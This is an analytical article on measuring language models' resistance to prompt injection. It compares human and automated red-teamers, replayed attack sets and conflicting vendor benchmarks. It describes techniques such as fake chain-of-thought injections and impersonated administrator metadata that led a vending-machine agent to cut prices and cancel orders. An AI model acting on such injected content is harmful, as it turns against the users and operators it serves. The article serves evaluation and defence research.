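The search program worked much like TAP, with Gemini 2.5 Pro revising the injections and another model scoring them. It ran once per scenario, with up to 800 queries to the target. The human attacks came from a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it.

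Pooling so many people makes a success rate near 100% easy to reach. If each contestant has only a 5% chance of breaking a hard scenario, and their attempts are independent, 100 contestants have a 99.4% chance of breaking it at least once. Similarly, the contestants as a group broke every scenario in the contest, including one in which only 0.2% of submissions succeeded. The target in that scenario was GPT-5 Mini, protected by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.

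The program had no such help. If it had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, three independent runs would raise that to 97%. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others. Still, the researchers saw large differences between runs and expected restarts to help significantly. Extra queries within one run helped less, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

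Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, compared with 69% for the program, a difference of about two scenarios. The other two broke fewer than the program did. People who attempt every scenario are probably more committed than most, so the program may have been better than a typical contestant. The results are consistent with the program being about as good as one strong individual and clearly worse than a crowd.

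The program had some information that contestants lacked. When it attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score, which showed whether a new draft was closer to getting past it. Contestants did not know that a defence might be running. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and as a group they used fewer queries than the program.

Contest results are also hard to compare. Contestants' submissions succeeded 28.8% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash without Spotlighting, a defence that marks the text the model should trust, and 43.7% of the time with it. It is more likely that different people attacked the two versions, or that contestants had improved by the time they attacked the second, than that the defence made the model so much easier to attack. A gap of this size between a person's success rate and a program's could have the same cause.

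The study concluded that human experts remained a valuable complement to automated attacks, "at least for now". That conclusion was reasonable in October 2025, but the study's automated attacker relied on a model that is now more than a year old, and a stronger model can raise success rates a lot. OpenAI's comparison doesn't settle whether GPT-Red now matches human attackers, because it did not compare GPT-Red with a crowd of people who had access to the same target.

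### Why users with scripts did better on Crucible

Mulla and colleagues studied 30 challenges on Crucible, which the security company Dreadnode runs. Most of the challenges ask the user to get a chatbot to reveal a hidden string, so most of the attacks are direct injections. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users between February 2024 and March 2025.

The success rates of 69.5% and 47.6% are the percentages of user-challenge pairs in which the user eventually solved the challenge, however many attempts it took. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. Mulla and colleagues counted a pair as automated if it involved any automation, which 347 pairs did. Users solved the challenge in 76.9% of the pairs where they used only automation and in 63.1% of those where they also worked by hand.

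On Crucible, automation usually meant a user-written script that sent many variations of a message. Some scripts adapted to the replies, while others worked through a list. Most were very different from a trained attacker such as GPT-Red, so the result is better evidence about persistence than about whether AI can replace a skilled person.

Mulla and colleagues did not ask users whether they had automated their attacks, so they inferred it from the logs. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models on less obvious cases. The classifier relied most on the number of requests, so the comparison between automated and manual attacks is partly a comparison between sessions with many requests and sessions with few.

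Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success whoever made it, a session of 8 attempts would succeed 4% of the time and one of 472 would succeed 91% of the time. A gap in success rates could therefore appear even if the two methods produced equally good attacks. Automation would still be an advantage in that case, since few people would send 472 messages by hand.

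Users also chose their own methods, and people who write scripts probably know more about security and care more about solving the challenge. A visitor who sent three messages and left counts as a manual failure, and 41% of users never solved anything. These differences would make automation look more successful even if the scripts didn't help.

Mulla and colleagues point out another kind of self-selection: users had more reason to write a script when a challenge was hard. Comparing the methods within each challenge largely removes this problem, and the automated success rate was higher in 25 of the 30 challenges. However, some of those comparisons involve only one or two automated users, and none corrects for differences in skill. Hard challenges may also explain why users who mixed the two methods did worse than users who only automated, since someone who failed by hand and then wrote a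 script would be in the mixed group.

People who solved a challenge by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. The gap may partly reflect which challenges were automated, since people have little reason to write a script for one they can solve by hand in 90 seconds.

Two successful attacks show what each method can do well. One script made 614 attempts on a chatbot that guarded a database table, and got the contents with a query that misspelt the table's name. Mulla and colleagues think a person would have given up much earlier. In another challenge, a person needed only 12 messages to get a secret by disguising the request as a riddle. Mulla and colleagues recommend having people come up with ideas and programs try the variations. This is plausible, but the Crucible data aren't enough to test it, because nobody assigned users to a method at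 random.

### Who discovered fake chain-of-thought attacks

A success rate doesn't show whether an automated attacker finds attacks that people miss. The best-known attack that may fit this description is the fake chain-of-thought attack, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's private reasoning. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding this "novel class" of direct injections, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

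People had already used the idea in public, in a red-teaming challenge on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. The challenge targeted OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and took place in August 2025, according to *Alignment Diagnostic* (2025), a contestant's account. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui entered an attack they called CoT (chain of thought) Forgery. According to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, they added invented deliberations about a made-up policy to the end of the user's message. That is a direct injection of the kind OpenAI describes.

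Arena participants used the indirect version in late 2025, and it narrowly had the highest success rate of any technique there. In March 2026, Ye and colleagues published their paper on the attack, in which they tested both forms.

OpenAI calls the paper by Ye and colleagues concurrent work and describes the attack as "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it. OpenAI doesn't date that discovery, but says it trained the precursors to GPT-Red over the six months before July 2026. If the early version dates from that period, people had used both forms of the attack before GPT-Red found it. An earlier experiment could have found the attack before the Kaggle contest, but OpenAI has published no evidence of one.

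The attacker could still have discovered the technique independently. OpenAI reports that early in training it told the defender to ignore its instructions, and that it began using fake reasoning only later. This progression is consistent with finding the technique by trial and error. However, independent discovery is hard to prove for a language model, because its original training text may have included public descriptions of the attack.

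The direct and indirect forms are the same technique delivered by different routes. In the direct form, the fake reasoning is in a user's message and justifies breaking a rule set by the system or developer. In the indirect form, it is in a web page or tool result and justifies an action that the user never requested. OpenAI's paper also includes an indirect example, in which GPT-Red edits a search result to look like the defender's thoughts and gets the defender to send out data.

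Ye and colleagues found that fake reasoning worked in both direct and indirect attacks. In the direct test, they added it to 313 harmful requests and tried them on six OpenAI models. The requests alone and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With fake reasoning, the success rate was 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models and above 80% for the others. In the indirect test, an agent had to summarise a web page that hid an instruction to upload a file of secrets. A fake user command usually failed, but adding fake reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% for every model.

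They also tested why the attack works. When they rewrote the fake reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate of the direct attack fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones as long as the style was right. If the model mainly responds to style, that would explain why the same technique works in both a user's message and a web page.

The Arena's success rate for fake reasoning was 4.3%, compared with more than 95% for GPT-Red's version on GPT-5.1. These rates are not comparable, because the first includes clumsy attempts on 13 models, most with reasoning turned off, while OpenAI took the second from an attacker that had specialised in strong versions of the attack. GPT-Red may well have improved on the Arena participants' attempts. But Ye and colleagues also reached high success rates by having an ordinary language model write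 the fake reasoning, without revision or training against the target.

The evidence shows that a program can find an important technique and apply it very effectively, but not that people had missed it. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* also produced a wide range of attacks, including encoded text, fake system logs and other languages, but after a quick review the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. Programs may have a clearer advantage in finding weaknesses that take hundreds of tedious attempts, like the misspelt table name on Crucible.

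### The vending-machine test

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent called Vendy that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have Vendy order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

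GPT-Red refined its attacks in the simulation and then achieved all three goals against the live agent. Its attack included fake metadata that made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and reported in July that new safeguards were being tested.

The test is valuable because benchmark attacks can depend on details of an artificial environment, and these attacks worked on a real system. GPT-Red also lacked some details of the model and software behind Vendy. But the simulation closely resembled the real system and showed the agent's tool calls, which an ordinary customer would not have seen. An outsider without such a simulation would have had to practise on Vendy itself, where a person might have noticed the failed attempts.

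Nobody reported giving people the same three goals, so the test can't show that GPT-Red found something people would have missed. Impersonating an authority was one of the most common techniques in the Arena, so a patient employee with a simulator might have found the same weakness. Asking a few employees to try would have taken little effort.

### What a fair comparison would need

Human and automated attackers should attack the same model version, with the same reasoning setting and safeguards, in scenarios that neither has seen. They should receive the same information about the task and the same feedback after each attempt. If the program gets token probabilities, people should at least get a score that shows whether they are getting closer. The same judge should apply the same test of success to both, and reviewers who don't know who wrote each attack should check a sample by hand.

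Testers also need to decide whether human attackers may use language models. Many skilled attackers now use them to draft or vary their attacks, so a test that bans them would measure an unrealistic attacker. A better design would randomly assign participants to work by hand or with an automated attacker, and run the automated attacker alone as a third group. That would remove the self-selection that makes the Crucible results hard to interpret.

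Testers cannot give human and automated attackers equal queries, time and money all at once. Suppose a person costs $50 an hour and sends 40 queries in that time, while a program costs $20 an hour and sends 2,000. If each side gets 200 queries, the person works for five hours and costs $250, while the program finishes in six minutes and costs $2. If each side gets $250, the person still sends 200 queries but the program sends 25,000. The person might win the first comparison and lose the second. Testers should therefore report success against queries, hours and money, so that readers can choose the measure that fits their situation.

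The cost of preparation is harder to assign. The computing power used to train GPT-Red may be cheap when spread over millions of attacks, but it would be extremely expensive for a single test. Expert red-teamers have also spent years learning their trade, and an hourly wage covers only part of the cost of that training.

The results should include success rates for individuals and for the whole group. Suppose 30 people attack a scenario and 6 of them break it. One person chosen at random has a 20% chance of being among the six. The formula for drawing stored attacks without repeats also works for drawing people, and it gives a team of five a 70% chance of including at least one of the six. The whole group has a 100% success rate. Testers could calculate the same three figures for the program by running it 30 times with different random starting points. *The Attacker Moves Second* compared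 the whole group's success rate for people with the result of a single run of the program.

Totals also don't always show how many scenarios both people and the automated attacker broke. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios and the human attacks broke 13%. Because these add up to less than 100%, GPT-Red could have broken all of the scenarios that the human attacks broke, or none of them, so the share that only people broke could be anywhere from zero to 13%. The other study's totals do show the overlap. People broke all 29 scenarios, including the 20 that the program broke, so nine fell only to people and none only to the program.

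Even this count covers scenarios rather than weaknesses. An attacker can break many scenarios with one trick, so reviewers should also group successful attacks by the weakness they exploit. In the invented example below, a program and a team of people attack the same 100 scenarios.

| | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken | 80 | 40 |
| Distinct weaknesses found | 5 | 12 |
| Weaknesses also found by the other side | 3 | 3 |
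| Weaknesses found only by this side | 2 | 9 |

The program breaks twice as many scenarios as people do, but it finds only five weaknesses, two of which people missed. People find nine that the program missed. If the developer fixes only the five weaknesses that the program found, the program's success rate falls to zero unless it can find new ones. If 25 of the scenarios that people broke depended on the other nine weaknesses, people can still break all 25, and a retest with the program alone would not detect this.

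The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses neither side found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same calculation here gives 5 × 12 ÷ 3 = 20 weaknesses in total. The two sides found 14 between them, which leaves about six undiscovered. The method assumes that the sides search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice both would probably find the easy ones first, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

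These counts depend on how finely the reviewers group the attacks. A program that produces many variations of one trick would look much more inventive if they counted each variation separately. Reviewers should set the categories before they see the attacks. They should also record how much harm each weakness allows, since nine trivial flaws may matter less than two serious ones.

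## Replayed attacks, and models trained against their own tester

Bringing back hundreds of people for every new model is expensive, and so is running a strong automated attacker. Testers therefore often store attacks that worked and replay them later. Replaying is cheap and tests every model on the same text. But a stored set contains only attacks that worked on some earlier model, and the choice of that model can change the result a great deal.

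A similar problem arises when a developer trains a model on one attacker's output and then tests it with the same attacker. A good score may mean that the model resists prompt injection in general, or only that it has learned to recognise that attacker's attacks.

### How testers build a static attack set

Dziemian and colleagues had 8,648 successful attacks from the 2025 Arena. They kept up to nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario, which left 2,679. The limit stops attacks on the weakest models from dominating the set. The Arena produced about 1,700 successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 60 on Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 28 to 1. The stored set has 344 and 44, a ratio of 8 to 1. It still leans towards weak models, since 45% of its attacks are on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's two Nova models, and only 13% are on the three Claude models.

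This balance matters because Opus 4.5 scores very differently on different parts of the set. It failed on 0% of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, on 2.5% of the full set, and on at least half of the 44 attacks that had already succeeded against it once. A tester could honestly report any of these figures as the success rate of known attacks against Opus 4.5.

The attacks that Gray Swan has published are even less representative. To avoid helping criminals, it released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Anyone who runs them on one of those closed models will therefore measure an attack success rate near zero, however vulnerable it is to other attacks. Gray Swan tests models on the full set on request.

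Stored sets of attacks also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on two of them. One contains known attacks on connectors, the links through which a model reads a user's email or calendar. The other covers search and function calling, in largely the same format but with stronger attacks. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of the first set and only 69.7% of the second. From the first set alone, OpenAI might have thought the problem was nearly solved. By September recent models had saturated both sets, and OpenAI dropped them, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

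### What the Arena replay found

Dziemian and colleagues ran each of the 2,679 attacks once against the 13 models from the competition and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with thinking off. They ran only 2,449 attacks against four models that can't process images. Success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked against.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
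|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. If so, a tester who wants a stored set of attacks to remain useful should collect them from the most robust models available, even though each attack takes far more attempts to find.

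The high transfer rates could partly reflect easy scenarios rather than unusually powerful attacks. The attacks on Opus 4.5 come only from scenarios in which somebody beat it, and those are probably easier for attackers in general. The attacks on Qwen3 VL come from a wider range, including scenarios in which Opus 4.5 never failed. Comparing attacks on both models within the same scenarios would separate the two explanations.

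Participants may also have written an attack for one model and adapted it to others, which would make attacks seem to transfer more naturally than they do. With only 44 attacks, the range of 44% to 81% corresponds to 19 to 36 successes, so a different sample could easily move any single figure by ten percentage points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the worst model in the live competition, where 8.5% of attempts against it succeeded. On replay, attacks succeeded against it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. All the replay rates are much higher than the live ones because the stored set leaves out the attempts that failed everywhere. In the live competition, a participant who found an easy scenario could beat Gemini there hundreds of times, and every success counted towards its rate. The stored set keeps at most nine of those successes, which is probably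 why Gemini's position changed. The live rate therefore depends on how easily people could repeat their successes against Gemini, while the replay rate measures how often attacks that beat a range of models work on it.

### Why the models that supplied the attacks look worse

Replaying stored attacks is biased against any model they were collected from, because only the attacks that worked on it were kept. Suppose Models A and B each fail on 2% of attempts, but mostly on different ones. People make 5,000 attempts against Model A alone and store the 100 that succeed. On replay, perhaps 50 work again on Model A and 10 work on Model B. The tester then reports success rates of 50% and 10% for two equally robust models.

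The obvious remedy is to leave out a model's own attacks when scoring it, but Dziemian and colleagues kept them so that every model would face the same set. Opus 4.5's own attacks make up 1.6% of the set but account for at least a third of its failures. Without them, its failure rate would fall from 2.5% to 1.7% or less.

The bias can also be too small to explain most of the difference between two models. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the set and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45%, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro was retested on attacks that had already worked against it. Even if all of those attacks had worked again, it would still have failed on 37% of the rest, so most of the improvement must be real. For Kimi K2, the bias hides part of a difference. Attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking on and 35% with it off, but only the thinking version was retested on attacks that had already worked against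 it. Thinking may therefore help Kimi K2 somewhat more than these figures suggest.

The same bias affects the newer benchmark behind Anthropic's July claim. For it, people attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios where a successful attack meant irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unwanted payment. Anthropic then removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that had worked on many of the models tried. It warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the others because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

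Selecting attacks that transfer makes the set less dependent on any one source model. It also removes attacks on weaknesses that only one model has, so a new model with an unusual weakness could do well on the benchmark and still be easy for an attacker who studied it to beat. The selection also depends on which models the attacks had to work on, and Anthropic does not list those models.

### GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

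OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red to test it. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

OpenAI tested indirect injection by having GPT-Red attack its models in scenarios copied from the Arena. Each release from GPT-5.3 onwards resisted the attacks better than the one before, and fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. OpenAI also replayed the human-written attacks from the 2025 Arena. The grader recorded one success, which OpenAI judged to be a grading mistake after inspecting it.

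On 3 August OpenAI added results for all three GPT-5.6 models to the system card. In the indirect test, GPT-Red attacked the models in scenarios similar to the Arena's. Its attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol's result matches the 96.23% resistance that OpenAI later used as the starting point for GPT-6 Astra.

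GPT-5.6 had an advantage in every test that used GPT-Red, because OpenAI had trained it against GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red had finished its own training by then, so its weights never changed in response to GPT-5.6, though it could still try draft attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them. Real attackers will have months to study GPT-5.6 and can develop approaches that were not in its training.

The result on human attacks doesn't have this problem, but the test was probably easier than it sounds. In OpenAI's earlier comparison, human red-teamers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in only 13% of scenarios, and people had probably written most of the stored attacks for weaker models. In the Arena replay, such attacks worked poorly on robust models. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 is more robust than GPT-5.1, but OpenAI reports no matching figure for GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show an improvement over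 that model.

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published results for GPT-5.6 on its set of 1,130 attacks. An attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, which OpenAI had called its most robust model, and 20.8% of the time against Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5.

### Why GPT-5.6 hardly improved on Anthropic's test

OpenAI's "under 4%" and Anthropic's 20.0% differ mostly because the companies count differently. OpenAI divides successful attacks by the total number of queries to the model, while Anthropic's 20.0% is the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts. With a single attempt, Anthropic's rate for Sol was 3.1%, close to OpenAI's 3.77%. The attackers and scenarios differ, so such close agreement is partly luck.

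OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more robust than GPT-5.5, but Anthropic found almost no difference. Both models faced the same attacks in Anthropic's test, so the difficulty of those attacks doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5.6's advantage nearly disappeared.

One likely reason is that OpenAI's comparison was unfair to GPT-5.5. Before the test, GPT-Red had trained extensively against a range of models that included GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.6. This is the same bias against source models, but with an automated attacker. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Both facts would make GPT-5.6 look better than GPT-5.5 in a test that uses GPT-Red, even if the two were equally robust against other attackers.

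OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. GPT-5.5 may therefore already have gained most of the general benefit of this kind of training, such as more reliably treating tool output as data rather than instructions. If so, further training could have taught GPT-5.6 mainly to resist the particular attacks that GPT-Red writes. OpenAI measures its largest improvements from GPT-5.1, which had no such training.

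The new scenarios and the selection of attacks could explain the result in a similar way. People wrote the attacks for tasks unlike those in OpenAI's training, and Anthropic kept the attacks that worked across many models. These attacks may rely on weaknesses that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 share and that GPT-Red seldom exploited. If so, GPT-5.6's extra training still did not help much against them.

Differences in settings are a weaker explanation. Both companies tested with reasoning on, although the amount may have differed. OpenAI tested without outside safeguards. Any safeguards running in Anthropic's test would have made Sol look better, so they can't explain its poor result unless they protected GPT-5.5 much more than GPT-5.6. OpenAI released a new version of Sol for ChatGPT on 6 August, according to its update notes, but both companies had already published their results by then.

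Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, and it selected the attacks and published the results in a document that promotes its own model. That is a good reason to be careful when comparing Claude and GPT models, and a result showing no progress at OpenAI is also convenient for Anthropic. But it is hard to see how Anthropic could have chosen attacks that were unfair to GPT-5.6 and not to GPT-5.5, since it selected attacks that worked on many models. Gray Swan could settle this by running the same attacks on both GPT models itself.

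The benchmark has only 28 scenarios, and one or two of them could shift either model's failure rate by several percentage points. Chance could therefore hide a small improvement, but it is unlikely to hide a large one. If GPT-5.6 had failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, as in OpenAI's best result for direct injection, its failure rate would have been about 3.5% instead of 20.0%.

Most likely, GPT-5.6 became much better at resisting GPT-Red and only slightly better, if at all, at resisting indirect attacks written by other people. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 0.05% figure, which covers only direct injections.

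### Three models in the opposite order

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests also rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. The table includes a third test, in which OpenAI replayed its stored attacks on search and function calling. All figures are attack success rates.

| Model | GPT-Red, indirect, per query | Anthropic's set, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's stored search and function-calling attacks |
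|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% | 9.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% | 5.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% | 10.3% |

Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol is the most expensive and Luna the cheapest. A customer who wanted the most robust one would choose differently depending on the test, because Luna looks best against GPT-Red and worst in the other two tests, while Terra is clearly best on the stored attacks.

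The differences in the GPT-Red test are small and may be due to chance. If GPT-Red made 1,000 queries to each model, Sol would have failed about 38 times and Luna 29, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If it made 10,000, the counts would be 377 and 294, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The differences are much larger in Anthropic's test, where Luna failed more than twice as often as Sol.

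The number of attempts could explain part of the reversal, but probably not Luna's position. Anthropic's set has about 40 attacks per scenario. If the fifteen attempts never repeat an attack, at least 3.2% of the attacks must work on Luna to produce its 43.9% rate, even when the successes are spread as widely as possible. That minimum is above Sol's one-attempt rate of 3.1%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 2.0% for Terra, so Terra could have had a lower one-attempt rate than Sol.

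Overfitting would also produce this pattern. All three models may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks about equally well, while the larger model was better at resisting unfamiliar ones. GPT-Red, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.5 and trained mainly to beat strong models, may also write attacks that work better on Sol than on Luna. For example, an attack that imitates elaborate reasoning might be less effective on a model that reasons more simply. A smaller model might also try to follow a planted instruction but fail, which would count as resistance. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the published rates.

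### Tests that can reveal overfitting

Developers can check for overfitting by testing a model on material held out of its training. New attacks from the same attacker show whether the model has merely memorised old ones. New scenarios show whether its resistance depends on familiar tasks, and new surfaces show whether it extends to other kinds of work. But a model could pass all these tests by recognising the attacker's style, so a tester also needs attackers whose work played no part in the training.

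OpenAI held out material of several kinds when it trained GPT-5.6.

| What OpenAI held out | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each surface, and all agentic coding | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% in every test and 89% in the best |
| Scenarios copied from the Arena | GPT-Red, attacking live | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
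| Attacks from the 2025 Arena | People | No valid successes |

The tests in the first row are the most demanding. OpenAI measured how often each attack worked on a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 still failed on at least 11% of the attacks in each of these tests, and on nearly half in the worst one. OpenAI says that grading errors and ambiguous cases prevent any model from reaching 100% on some of its tests, so some of these failures may not be real. Even so, the headline figure of 0.05% is a poor guide to how well GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red's best indirect attacks.

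The held-out attacks were deliberately harder than the ones in training, so these failures don't prove overfitting. A random split would be a clearer test. If GPT-5.6 resisted the attacks it had trained on much better than equally strong unseen ones, that would suggest memorisation. OpenAI's split shows instead that training on weak attacks helps considerably against strong ones, which is perhaps more useful to know in practice.

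Holding out all of agentic coding is also a good test, since GPT-5.6 had to apply what it learned from browsing, email and other tools to a kind of work that uses different files and commands. But the attacker was still GPT-Red, which is also a limitation of the copied Arena scenarios.

OpenAI used six benchmarks for direct injection. Five came from its own automated attackers, and the sixth, TensorTrust, uses attacks that players wrote to get past a password in an online game. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six. It resisted 95.9% of stored fake chain-of-thought attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Even in OpenAI's own tests, the specialised attacker behind those attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 about 4% of the time, roughly 80 times as often as GPT-Red's direct injections in general.

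The tests using human attacks from the Arena and TensorTrust are therefore the only ones here that include no attacks written by GPT-Red or related models. Both replay attacks written by people who had never seen GPT-5.6. OpenAI did not report a test in which a new attacker, human or automated, could study GPT-5.6 and adapt to it. Such a test would have been the best check on whether the model had overfitted to GPT-Red.

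OpenAI went further with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, but only for jailbreaks. A held-out attacker wrote half of the stored jailbreaks, and the attackers in the multi-turn tests were also held out and quite different from those used in training. OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection again used GPT-Red. The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra, a factor of 18. But OpenAI had continued to train against automated attackers, so the comparison has the same weakness as before. Running Anthropic's 1,130 attacks on both Sol and Astra would show how much of the improvement extends to attacks that GPT-Red did not write.

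## How rankings change with the task, the settings and the safeguards

Rankings can reverse between tests, even within one company's results. In a July system card, Anthropic claimed that Opus 5 was the most robust model evaluated, referring to results on Gray Swan's stored attacks. The card also reports three other tests, and Opus 5 came first in only one of them.

### Four Claude models on four tests

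The table shows results that Anthropic published in July for four of its models, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards.

| Test | Who attacked | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External benchmark, within 15 attempts | Competition participants, whose stored attacks Gray Swan replayed | 2.0% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Coding, per attempt | Shade, trained against earlier models | 0.56% | 0.45% | 0.31% | 7.03% |
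| Computer use, per attempt | Shade, trained directly on the test cases | 0.54% | 0.82% | 2.25% | 7.14% |
| Browsing, per attempt | Professional red-teamers | 3.70% | 29.7% | 0.93% | 31.5% |

Readers can compare the models within a row, but not the first row with the rest, because it allows 15 attempts.

Sonnet 5 came last on the external benchmark and first in coding and browsing. Mythos 5 came second on three tests, but in browsing it was eight times as vulnerable as Opus 5. Anthropic had reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark, but that result did not show its weakness in browsing.

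Some of these differences are too small to support a ranking. The external benchmark averages over 28 scenarios, so Sonnet 5's 5.9% equals about 1.7 broken scenarios and Opus 5's 2.0% about 0.6. A single scenario could account for the whole gap between first and last place. In coding, Shade broke 7 of 40 scenarios against Sonnet 5 and 13 against Opus 5, a difference that could also be due to chance. In browsing, attempts succeeded four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but the attackers broke almost the same number of scenarios, 11 and 9 out of 129.

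The large differences are more reliable. Attackers succeeded in 81 browsing scenarios against Opus 4.8, 71 against Mythos 5 and 11 against Opus 5, and chance can't plausibly explain Opus 5's lead over the other two. In coding, attempts succeeded at least twelve times as often against Opus 4.8 as against any of the other models.

### Why these tests can't separate the task from the attacker

Mythos 5's browsing result could mean that the model is unusually vulnerable when it browses, or that the professional red-teamers' attacks work unusually well against it and would have worked in coding too. The surface, the attacker and the number of attempts all changed between tests, so the table can't show which change moved Mythos 5 from second place to third.

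The browsing attacks may not have been written for these models. In July Anthropic listed the browsing test among its adaptive evaluations. In September it described a 110-scenario version in the system card for a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, and no longer called it adaptive. Anthropic explained that it had taken the attacks from tests against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, which seems likely, Opus 4.8 was at a disadvantage because it is the next model in the same line.

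A tester could separate the effect of the attacker from the effect of the surface by running every attacker on every surface. With three of each, that would take nine tests of each model, all with the same number of attempts.

Anthropic's September results suggest that the surface matters even when the attackers are of the same type. On an enlarged version of Gray Swan's benchmark, where competition participants wrote all the attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases in graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Some of the difference may come from how hard the particular scenarios are.

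The attacker matters at least as much. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The success rate against Sonnet 5 rose from 0.3% to 19.47%, with thinking on and no safeguards against injection in both runs. This was a 65-fold increase, while in July's coding test the rate for the most vulnerable of the four models was only 23 times that of the most robust.

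### Thinking can help or hurt

With thinking on, Opus 4.8 was less vulnerable in one test and more vulnerable in another. The table combines July results for Opus 4.8 with September results for two newer models. All are attack success rates per attempt, without safeguards against injection.

| Model and test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 6.21% | 7.14% |
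| Opus 4.8, browsing | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 3.57% | 0.18% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 4.86% | 2.25% |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger Shade | 84.94% | 90.93% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger Shade | 40.30% | 19.47% |

The September figures correct a mistake in the July figures. Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used thinking, because a change in the default settings had switched it on. In July, the attack success rate for Opus 5 in computer use therefore seemed about the same with thinking on (0.54%) and off (0.39%). In the September figures, with thinking actually off, attacks succeeded 3.57% of the time, about twenty times as often as in the matching run with thinking on. The mistake did not affect Opus 4.8, which belongs to an earlier generation.

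The setting also changes how far apart the models are. In computer use, Sonnet 5 was about 12 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 with thinking on, but only 1.4 times as vulnerable with it off. A customer who turned thinking off to save time or money would lose most of Opus 5's apparent advantage. The exact ratios are uncertain because the test has only 14 scenarios.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the effect varies. Thinking gives a model more opportunity to notice that an instruction came from a web page and not from the user, but also more opportunity to rationalize following a plausible instruction.

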